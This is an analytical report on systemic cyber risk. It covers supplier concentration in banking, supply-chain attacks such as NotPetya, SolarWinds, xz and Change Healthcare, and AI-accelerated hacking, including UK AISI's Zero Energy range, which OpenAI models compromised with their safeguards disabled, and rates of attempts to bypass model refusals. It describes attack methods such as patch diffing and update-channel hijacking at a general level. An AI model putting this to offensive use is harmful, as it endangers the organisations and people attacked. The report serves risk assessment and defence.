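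Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, built an index that tries to include those spillovers, using data on about 5,000 financial and technology companies. They multiply measures of each firm's weakness to attack and its importance to the financial system, add up the results, and multiply the total by a measure of how active attackers are. A technology supplier's importance comes from its customers. Suppose a vendor serves 40 banks, each with an importance of 5, and each bank depends on the vendor for half of its operations. The vendor's importance is then 40 × 5 × 0.5 = 100, twice that of a large bank that scores 50, although the vendor holds no deposits.

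Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple were among the largest contributors, and their products also had some of the highest numbers of known flaws. The index is useful for comparing firms and quarters, but it does not estimate the probability of a disaster or the size of losses.

Mid-sized banks may be more exposed to weak suppliers than the largest or smallest ones. At a conference in April 2026, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued that the top dozen firms watch their vendors closely and that the smallest 3,000 have handed their defences to capable contractors. The thousand or so firms in between are more likely to choose vendors that promise to be faster or cheaper, according to the New York Fed's *Navigating the Complex Landscape of Cyber Risk to Financial Stability* (2026). IBM sells services to banks, so Krishna has a commercial interest in the argument, but it fits the finding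 that large banks coped better with a supplier's failure.

### The Chase outage of November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, the day of United's weights failure, thousands of people had trouble reaching their accounts at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. The trouble lasted for hours, and some people could not withdraw money or complete transactions, according to Mack, Casiano and Curto (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*. Chase said customers still had access to their funds and that some transactions were only slow.

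Customers of other banks noticed too. U.S. Bank warned of possible delays with Zelle, a service for sending money between people's bank accounts, although its own systems were not directly affected. Zelle's operator replied that its network was fully working (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Both statements can be true, because a Zelle payment needs a working bank at each end as well as a working network.

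Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026) reports that Chase's spokesman blamed a bug in a hardware system on the bank's own premises. The spokesman denied that the failure was systemic, since other banks noticed it only when they dealt with Chase. But a cash shortage also spreads through other banks' dealings with the one that has failed. The failure stayed small mainly because it lasted only hours, and there were no reports that Chase had stopped sending large payments. The bank did not disclose who wrote the faulty software, so it is unclear whether this was a vendor's failure.

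The outage came three days after the FAA's ground stop, and the timing encouraged talk of a coordinated attack. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts saw no sign of hacking or a common cause. Americans reported nearly six million problems to the website Downdetector in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five.

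### Whether finance is better protected

Finance has defences that airlines lack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cut off several banks in lower Manhattan, American regulators in 2003 asked the firms at the centre of payments and trading to keep distant backup sites and aim to recover within two hours. Banks can also make up missed payments until the end of the day, which the Federal Reserve can extend, as it did for the clients of the attacked company. The Federal Reserve can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but an airline that is short of rested crews cannot borrow them. The credit rating agency Moody's has argued that banks' deep defences will help them even against attackers using the newest AI models, according to *The AI Vulnerability Arms Race* (Sivesind, 2026).

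These defences work best when the records are intact. A backup site usually copies every change from the main site within seconds, so it protects a bank against a fire, but it also copies corrupted balances. A second site doesn't help either if it shares the first one's security software, as Delta's backups did. Eisenbach and colleagues warn that a bank with corrupted data might have to rebuild its records by checking them against those of its counterparties. The Federal Reserve could lend to other banks in the meantime, but that would not establish how much each customer was owed.

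Depositors can also lose confidence in a bank much faster than technicians can repair computers. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. The bank could not move enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow what it needed. Bond losses, rather than a computer fault, set off the run. It was over in two days, whereas repairs after the CrowdStrike outage took about ten.

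A cyber attack might cause a slower run than bad news about a bank's finances because, as Eisenbach and colleagues point out, customers gain nothing by being first if they cannot withdraw anything. But customers may withdraw money from other banks that they fear are next, especially if nobody knows which ones the attackers have reached. Darrell Duffie and Joshua Younger argued in 2019 that banks could probably survive such a run because they can borrow heavily from the Federal Reserve. They saw a greater danger to the economy if firms outside banking became reluctant to send payments through their usual banks, as Chang and colleagues summarise.

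The July 2024 outage gave little reason for panic, since CrowdStrike identified the cause within hours and nobody's money was missing. The failures at ION and Chase did not cause runs either. These cases are good evidence that finance can absorb an outage of a few hours, or the loss of a modest supplier for several days. No large bank has yet lost its records or been unable to send payments for a week, so the argument that such a failure would be more dangerous relies on simulations and on runs with other causes. At the 2026 conference, Patricia Mosser of Columbia University suggested that the industry may already be doing fairly well at prevention and should devote more time to recovery.

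## How attackers use trusted suppliers to reach many victims

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed customers' computers because the customers had trusted the company's software to install such files automatically and read them in the kernel. An intruder who takes over a vendor's update channel gets that kind of access at every customer at once, instead of having to break into each organisation separately, as is normally the case. This is one form of supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust.

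### An update channel in hostile hands

On 2 November 2026, shortly after 02:00 UTC, an attacker used stolen credentials to upload fake updates to the distribution system for cPGuard, a program made by OPSSHIELD to protect web-hosting servers. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 servers installed one over the next 70 minutes or so and ran it with full administrative control. The update copied password files and access keys and left a backdoor so the attacker could return. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says the company detected the attack within 12 hours. The company then used the same distribution system to send out a clean version that removed the known backdoor, but the stolen credentials could still work until customers changed them.

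The faulty CrowdStrike file was live for about as long as it took the cPGuard update to spread, but it crashed nearly 2,900 times as many machines, largely because CrowdStrike had more customers. Having many customers rely on one vendor therefore makes accidents worse and also makes that vendor a more valuable target for attackers.

Free software components offer a similar route. Earlier in 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner. The developers of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to AI models, used Trivy in their automated build. Malicious code passed from Trivy into LiteLLM, so an organisation could be exposed without ever having installed Trivy. The tainted LiteLLM versions reached an estimated 2,500 organisations in the 40 minutes they were online, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).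 The security firm CloudSEK reconstructed the number of organisations from indirect evidence and says it needs independent checking.

### NotPetya and the rebuilding of Maersk

The most destructive supply-chain attack so far began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Russian military hackers put malicious code into an update of MeDoc, a Ukrainian tax and accounting program, which *Maersk NotPetya Cyberattack (2017)* (Babumba, 2026) lists as the way in. The code, which researchers named NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand, but it was a wiper, and victims had no working way to get their data back even if they paid.

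NotPetya then spread by itself. It reached about 200,000 computers, partly through a Windows flaw that became public through a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). WannaCry had used the same flaw a month earlier. This time, patching the flaw was not enough, because NotPetya had other ways to move through a company's network. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices were exposed too, because one infected office could pass the malware to the rest of the firm. The food company Mondelez was among the victims, and NotPetya disrupted production and shipping at Reckitt Benckiser, which makes Dettol and Durex, for up to two months.

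The security firm ESET put 80% of NotPetya's damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That is probably a share of infected computers rather than of money, since the largest losses that companies disclosed were at multinationals. One estimate from early 2018 put the total cost at more than $1.2 billion. The White House spoke that February of "billions of dollars", and its former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert later confirmed a figure of more than $10 billion to *Wired*. Disclosed corporate losses account for only part of that $10 billion, so it is best treated as a rough official estimate. Russia denied responsibility.

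Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost most of its computers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he said would normally take six months, SecurityWeek reported. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, by Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, describes more than 60,000 infected PCs and a complete rebuild that took five weeks and involved more than 130 Deloitte staff. Both accounts can be right if ten days brought back what Maersk needed to operate and the rest took until August.

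Meanwhile, employees ran Maersk's worldwide shipping line largely by hand, and CIO Dive reports that, according to Snabe, volume fell by only 20%. Maersk still expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*.

Maersk also needed some luck to rebuild. It kept its directory of users and permissions on many servers that copied one another, and NotPetya wiped nearly all of them. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken its server offline before the attack, according to Andy Greenberg in *Wired*. The other copies failed together, as Delta's backups did in 2024.

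### SolarWinds and the choice of a few victims

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in Orion's updates and spied on governments and businesses for almost nine months before anyone noticed. That December, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that the victims included the US Treasury and Commerce departments. US officials blamed Russian intelligence, and Russia denied it.

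About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded a tainted version of its software, but the attackers used the backdoor against fewer than 100, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. SolarWinds says some of those who downloaded it could not have been affected. Early reports that treated all 18,000 as hacked therefore overstated the number of victims by a factor of at least 180.

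A spy who can reach all of a supplier's customers has good reason to hack only a few, because each extra victim makes discovery more likely. Suppose each hacked customer has a 1% chance of noticing the intrusion and warning everyone else. With ten victims, the chance that somebody notices is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. By ignoring minor customers, a spy gives up a little information and gains months of access to the important ones. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would not face this trade-off, because the victims would find out anyway.

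Later spies have worked the same way. In early 2026, hackers tampered with the installers of DAEMON Tools, a disk utility. According to *Batten Down Your Packages*, a review by Google's threat analysts (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), the hackers used the first stage of the attack to survey the computers it reached and sent more powerful tools only to selected ones.

### The xz backdoor and a slow login

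The attack on xz Utils could have been far larger. This free compression tool is part of most versions of Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, and a single volunteer had long maintained it. In May and June 2022, people on its mailing list pressed for more maintainers, according to the timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025). A new contributor, apparently using a false name, gradually took on more of the work and gained the right to publish releases. Only eight of that person's contributions contained malicious code, and the others looked like the ordinary work of an enthusiastic volunteer.

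The first version with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. The backdoor could have let its author take control of affected servers over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later because logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he explained that he first assumed only the copy from Debian, a Linux distributor, was affected, then discovered that the backdoor was in the original. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, 33 days after the release.

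Most of the affected systems were very new editions of Linux or ones that take every new version at once, according to Linux Compatible. Organisations usually run their servers on slower, stable editions, which had not yet adopted the backdoored version of xz. That delay worked like a staged rollout, although nobody had designed it for this purpose. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). That figure counts programs rather than computers, but it indicates how widely the backdoor might have spread if the stable editions had adopted it.

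Freund's discovery is encouraging because anyone can inspect free software, but he was not looking for an attack when he found this one. Others may have gone unnoticed, so it is hard to estimate how often such attacks happen.

### Change Healthcare and a sector that could not bill

An attacker can disrupt a supplier's customers by attacking only the supplier. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, prescriptions and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three American patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*.

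Criminals used stolen credentials to enter Change Healthcare's network on 12 February 2024, through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They copied data for nine days and set off ransomware on 21 February. UnitedHealth did not yet know how the attackers had got in, so it cut Change off from everyone else, its chief executive told the Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). No malware spread beyond Change, but customers still lost the service.

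By 7 March, 99% of pharmacies could process claims again. On 1 May, ten weeks after the attack, Change's payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level. The attackers had also locked the backup systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*, so UnitedHealth rebuilt much of the infrastructure from scratch.

After the Change Healthcare hack, hospitals kept treating patients but could not collect payment. In a March survey of about 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024), 94% reported financial damage, 74% reported effects on patient care, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. These percentages may be too high, because hospitals in trouble had more reason to respond and the association lobbies for hospitals. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, lent about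 $9 billion during 2024 to providers whose payments had stopped and put its own costs at $3.09 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*.

Change touched a third of patient records, but Witty told the senators that it processed about 6% of all American health care payments. Its market share alone would hardly have shown the danger. The US Justice Department had tried to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change in 2022, but its case was about market power and access to rivals' data, Healthcare Dive reported, and a judge allowed the purchase.

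### Accident and attack compared

| Event | Reach | Duration | Data | Opponent during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 (accident) | 8.5 million computers | About ten days for nearly all | Mostly intact | None |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 200,000 computers | Ten days to five weeks at Maersk | Destroyed | Damage already done |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | 18,000 downloads, fewer than 100 hacked | Almost nine months undetected | Copied | Possibly still inside |
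| Change Healthcare, 2024 | One company's network, and hospitals across the country | Two weeks for pharmacies, about two months for claims and payments | Locked and stolen | More extortion after the ransom |

The CrowdStrike outage reached more than 40 times as many computers as NotPetya, but technicians could repair each one by deleting a file. The median interruption to a hospital's record-sharing connection lasted about five hours. When an attack forces a hospital into its downtime procedures, they last more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the second figure leaves out attacks that hospitals repelled or barely noticed.

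An attacker also makes it harder to know when a repair is finished, as Collins Aerospace reportedly found in 2025. UnitedHealth paid $22 million to have its stolen data deleted, but the gang took the money and disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner had kept a copy, and a second gang demanded another payment, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*. UnitedHealth did not pay again. The stolen files covered 192.7 million people.

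### Whether a worse attack is likely

No attacker has combined the reach of the CrowdStrike update with the destructiveness of NotPetya. Because each has happened separately, an attack with both is technically plausible, and it would be much worse than either event. In the earlier example, 50 technicians repaired 10,000 crashed computers in 50 hours. If every machine took two hours to reinstall, they would need 400 hours, or almost 17 days of continuous work, and any data without a clean backup would be lost. Outside help would also run short. Deloitte sent more than 130 people to Maersk alone, and sending as many to each of the 298 large American companies that used CrowdStrike in 2024 would take nearly 39,000 consultants at once.

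A catastrophic attack would require a motive as well as access, and most attackers have had reasons not to do as much damage as they could. Vanderlee and Carrera report that hijacks of commercial vendors' software remain rare, and that the few in 2025 and early 2026 were mostly for espionage and deliberately hit few targets. Attacks on free components are growing quickly, and the number of malicious packages that researchers identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. But these attacks are more conspicuous, so defenders usually find them sooner, and the attackers mostly want credentials to use or sell. The cPGuard attacker had full control of nearly 3,000 servers and could have wiped them, but copied their passwords instead.

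Ransomware gangs need victims who can pay, which discourages them from destroying data permanently more than it discourages them from disrupting services. The ransom at Change Healthcare was less than 1% of what the attack cost its owner, UnitedHealth, so the gang gained almost nothing from most of the harm it did. Destroying the data permanently would have removed the company's reason to pay. But a gang that wants money from one company can still stop a whole sector if the sector relies on that company, and the gang may not know or care that it does.

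Restraint by states is harder to judge. The SolarWinds hackers had a way into thousands of networks and left most of them alone, which is better evidence of restraint than the absence of an attack. But they were spying, and destroying systems would have ended the operation. NotPetya came from a state already in conflict with its main target, and the attackers accepted, or failed to prevent, damage around the world. The US government promised "international consequences" and in 2020 charged six Russian military intelligence officers, a mild response to billions of dollars of damage.

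War could also remove the reasons for holding back. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had kept hidden access to energy, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies involvement. A government with such a plan would have good reason to save its best access for a crisis, so its restraint in peacetime is weak evidence of what it would do in a war.

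## How AI speeds up attacks, and the patching that answers them

Breaking into a well-run network takes skilled people and a lot of time, which limits even attackers who have a motive. AI reduces the need for both. It is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government agency that advises organisations on attacks.

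An attacker has to find a vulnerability, develop a working way to attack it (an exploit) and use it against particular networks. Many attackers also trick people into letting them in. The evidence on how much AI helps is strong for some of these steps and weak for others.

### Finding flaws

Software makers are fixing flaws at record rates. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 in the previous month, and Horne credited AI with speeding up the work (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The kernel project labels almost any bug fix as a possible vulnerability, so many of the 1,000 were probably minor.

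Tests of individual models give a cleaner comparison. The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for unreported flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for a model. On a separate test of complete attacks, from planning to recovery from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

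### From a patch to an exploit

A patch repairs a flaw but also shows where it was. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, find the code that changed, work out the flaw and write an exploit for computers that still run the old version. This used to take a specialist days or weeks.

AI models are now very good at writing exploits. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The benchmark can therefore no longer measure further progress, and it does not measure how long real attackers take to exploit a flaw after a patch comes out.

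CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of flaws that it knows attackers have used. It added 246 in the first nine months of 2026, against 245 in all of 2025, according to *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026). The monthly rate rose by a third, from about 20 to about 27. This is consistent with attackers writing exploits faster, but better detection could also explain some of the increase, and the list does not record whether an attacker used AI.

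### Many intrusions at once

Once inside a network, an attacker has to explore it, collect passwords and move from one machine to the next. Criminals took an average of 29 minutes to start moving between machines in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, according to CrowdStrike figures that Stevenson quotes. CrowdStrike also recorded an 89% rise in activity by attackers using AI.

The NCSC has since seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, beginning in September 2026. The attackers use software that security professionals built to test their clients' defences, which lets AI agents carry out an intrusion step by step. They run it on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models to which they have bought illegal access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency as saying that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses,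 and that the tools give a typical attacker more speed, scale and persistence but no new ability.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI agents from several leading companies also got into real organisations' systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a more dramatic figure. A link to AI could mean anything from a better-written email to an automated break-in, so the figure is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

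### The Zero Energy test

The best evidence on complete intrusions by AI models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI had planted a route into that network for the models to find.

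Zero Energy, its successor, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the usual defence recommendations and did not deliberately leave a way in. It gave each model only a general instruction to compromise the network. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

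| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded 12 times in a row, which does not prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a 78% success rate would do this only about one time in 20. AISI had expected the range to last much longer and was surprised by the speed of progress, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

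The test was easier than a real attack. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, explains that the network was smaller than a typical company's and that no security staff were watching it. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The test therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection, stay hidden for months or do lasting damage. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

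AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. They are not fully independent, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

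OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

At the median cost, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000 in model use and require very few people. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, even likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies. 陈 reports that open models usually trail the best ones by four to six months, so criminals may have similar ability without any safeguards during 2027. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a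 response* (2026) that this progress changes the risk for all organisations.

### Deceiving people

AI can write a convincing message in any language and imitate a familiar voice, so it should make fraud cheaper to commit, but there is little good evidence of how large the effect has been. In a World Economic Forum survey, 73% of respondents said that cyber-enabled fraud had affected them or someone in their network during 2025, but the survey did not separate out fraud that used AI.

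The 73% also sounds more alarming than it is, because respondents could count fraud against people they knew as well as against themselves. If each respondent answered for themselves and ten acquaintances, and fraud struck people independently, a victim rate of only 11% would produce roughly that figure. The survey is better evidence of what worries executives. Chief executives ranked fraud as their top cyber concern, while heads of security remained more worried about ransomware and the supply chain.

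### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 AI-assisted research exposed two flaws in the programming language PHP. An attacker could use them to run programs on some web servers without logging in. Both were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every page request uses. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), roughly 70% of the sites whose server language is known use PHP. WordPress, a publishing system written in PHP, powers about 40% of all websites.

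The first signs came from a 2024 audit by the security firm Quarkslab, PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing one of the reported problems, a PHP developer noticed a wider memory fault. Nobody had a concrete way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, called this "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

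On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit through an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to exploit the 2024 fault, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) dates Calif's reports of both flaws to 11 August, while the Foundation's account gives that date only for the older one. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in identifying the problem. The same model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so AI can help find flaws well before it can carry out a complete intrusion.

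The developers then worked on the fix for ten weeks and gave it to distributors in advance so that everyone could update at once. Two days before the planned release, rumours of the flaws spread online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its demonstration. Early on 21 October the distributor Chainguard released copies of PHP containing the fix. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. The PHP project published its own release later that day, one day ahead of schedule.

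Much of the visible disruption was precautionary, because many website owners took their sites offline before they knew whether attackers had a working exploit. Government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland did this, as did the Internet Archive. Scribner put the number of sites taken down at dozens and Greig at hundreds, but neither figure is a systematic count. The security company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks, and one startup owner reported a theft of source code. A day after the release, Scribner wrote that many organisations had so far avoided serious harm.

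The number of systems at risk is uncertain because researchers counted different things. Forlini reports that Palo Alto Networks identified 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations. VirusTotal, a service for analysing suspicious files, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of those addresses, or 15%, ran versions that the PHP project no longer repairs. The share of websites without repairs may differ, because one address can serve many websites and some Linux distributors repair old versions themselves.

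Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the patch. This is much higher than 15%, probably because many servers run a version that still gets patches but have nobody to install them.

### The race between patching and attack

Until a fix is public, the people who find a flaw can protect others by keeping it secret. After that, system owners have to install the fix before attackers can use what it reveals about the flaw. In the PHP case, some of the information leaked before the fix was public.

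| Date | Event | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the memory fault | The PHP team, which knows of no practical attack |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI report how serious it is | The PHP team and a few researchers |
| 20 October | News of the flaws spreads online | Attackers know that serious flaws exist, and owners have no patch |
| 21 October, early | Chainguard releases copies with the fix | Attackers can study the repair, and only Chainguard's users can install it |
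| 21 October, later | The PHP project releases the patch | Everyone |
| 23 October | Another PHP flaw becomes public | Attackers know of it, and owners have no patch |
| 19 November | The PHP project is preparing critical updates to fix that flaw | Owners are still waiting |

The last two entries come from Arghire (2026), *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. By then, the flaw had been public for 27 days without a fix.

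The effect of a faster exploit depends on how quickly owners patch. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched systems install the update each week. If attackers need four weeks to write an exploit, only one system in 16 is still vulnerable when they finish.

| Exploit ready after | Systems still vulnerable if all owners eventually patch | Systems still vulnerable if half never patch |
|---|---|---|
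| Four weeks | 6% | 53% |
| One week | 50% | 75% |
| One day | 91% | 95% |

AI makes the bottom row more likely. Owners who update regularly can respond by updating sooner, and the NCSC now advises patching within hours, 陈 reports. Faster patching doesn't protect systems that nobody maintains, so the agency also wants organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and retire old ones.

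Patching is also limited by the time of the people who write the patches. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom must read each report and try to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. The PHP Foundation reports that between 1 July and 21 October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and spent time on over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated known problems or could not be reproduced. AI helps the team sort reports, but it also makes it easier for outsiders to send them.

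### When the repair causes the outage

Patching faster usually means making more changes and testing each one less. Suppose a company makes 200 software changes a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage. It can expect one such outage every five years. If urgent patches triple the number of changes and shorter testing doubles the risk of each, it can expect 600 × 0.2% = 1.2 outages a year, six times as many.

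Delaying a patch also carries risk. Suppose a patch has a 0.2% chance of crashing a company's systems, and a one-day trial would catch four out of five such defects. The trial cuts the risk of a crash by 0.16 percentage points but leaves the company exposed to attack for another day. If the chance of an attack that day is 0.01%, the company should run the trial. If a working exploit is already circulating and the chance is 2%, it should patch at once, assuming an attack would do at least as much damage as a crash.

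A staged rollout makes this choice easier because the first small group serves as the trial. But the last group to receive the patch is exposed for longest, and AI makes that delay more dangerous. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike took an extreme approach to the same problem by sending pattern files to every customer at once.

### Whether patching caused the outages of November 2026

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, published on 3 December 2026, James Lindsay discussed November's failures at Microsoft, United, Delta, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations with Adam Segal, who runs the think tank's digital policy programme. Lindsay concluded that efforts to patch vulnerabilities found by AI appeared to have caused the failures. He thought delayed flights and a temporary loss of online banking were minor harms worth accepting to prevent worse attacks.

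Lindsay cites government officials who found that neither hostile governments nor criminals were responsible. That rules out an attack, but it does not establish that patching was to blame, and the operators' explanations give that theory little support.

| Failure | Operator's explanation | Fit with hurried security patching |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, 13 November | A flood of traffic destabilised old equipment during a network upgrade | A change went wrong, but it was an upgrade from copper to fibre |
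| Microsoft 365, mid-November | A months-old bug, more traffic and reduced server capacity | Possible if a patch introduced the bug |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in its own systems | Possible, but the bank did not say what introduced the bug |
| United, 16 November | A technology problem | Unknown |
| Delta, 22 November | A failure of its weight-and-balance automation | Unknown |

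None of these explanations includes a security patch. Companies have reasons to be vague, so their silence is weak evidence against the theory, but the FAA and Microsoft gave enough detail to suggest other causes. Walker wrote that most of the outages had been attributed to patching, although she does not list it as a cause of the outages at Chase, United, the FAA or Microsoft.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that goes back decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code. She compared them to a broken traffic light that backs up cars until the surrounding streets are jammed too. Microsoft's failure fits that description, because its servers were overwhelmed as they tried to recover. But her explanation mainly accounts for why small faults grew, and a hurried patch could start a cascade just as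 a faulty cable could.

David Woods, a systems engineering specialist at Ohio State University, blamed pressure to work faster and more cheaply, which leads organisations to cut tests and safeguards. His argument is compatible with Lindsay's but does not depend on AI. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems themselves contribute to the failures by writing and changing code.

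Downdetector's counts provide a rough test of whether hurried patching was causing many failures, which should have pushed outages above their usual number. The site recorded three major outages in the 30 days to mid-November, fewer than the typical five. If outages happen independently at an average of five per 30 days, three or fewer will occur about 27% of the time. That chance would fall to about 6% if patching had raised the average by 50%, and to about 1% if it had doubled the average.

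The count therefore makes a large rise unlikely but does not rule out a small one. It ended before Delta's failure on 22 November and misses faults that the public does not notice. User reports probably reached a record in the week to 16 November because the affected services have many users and several well-known ones failed within days of each other. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Walker that people tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

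Hurried patching is risky and may have contributed to one or more of the November failures, but there is almost no direct evidence that it caused all of them. Detailed accounts from the companies, like the one CrowdStrike published in August 2024, could settle this by identifying the change that started each failure.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. PHP's developers, for example, had several possible repairs in 2024 and could not agree on one. Defenders also have to be more careful with automation, because a company whose AI agent crashes its own server has caused the outage it was trying to prevent, while an attacker loses little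 by crashing a victim's server.

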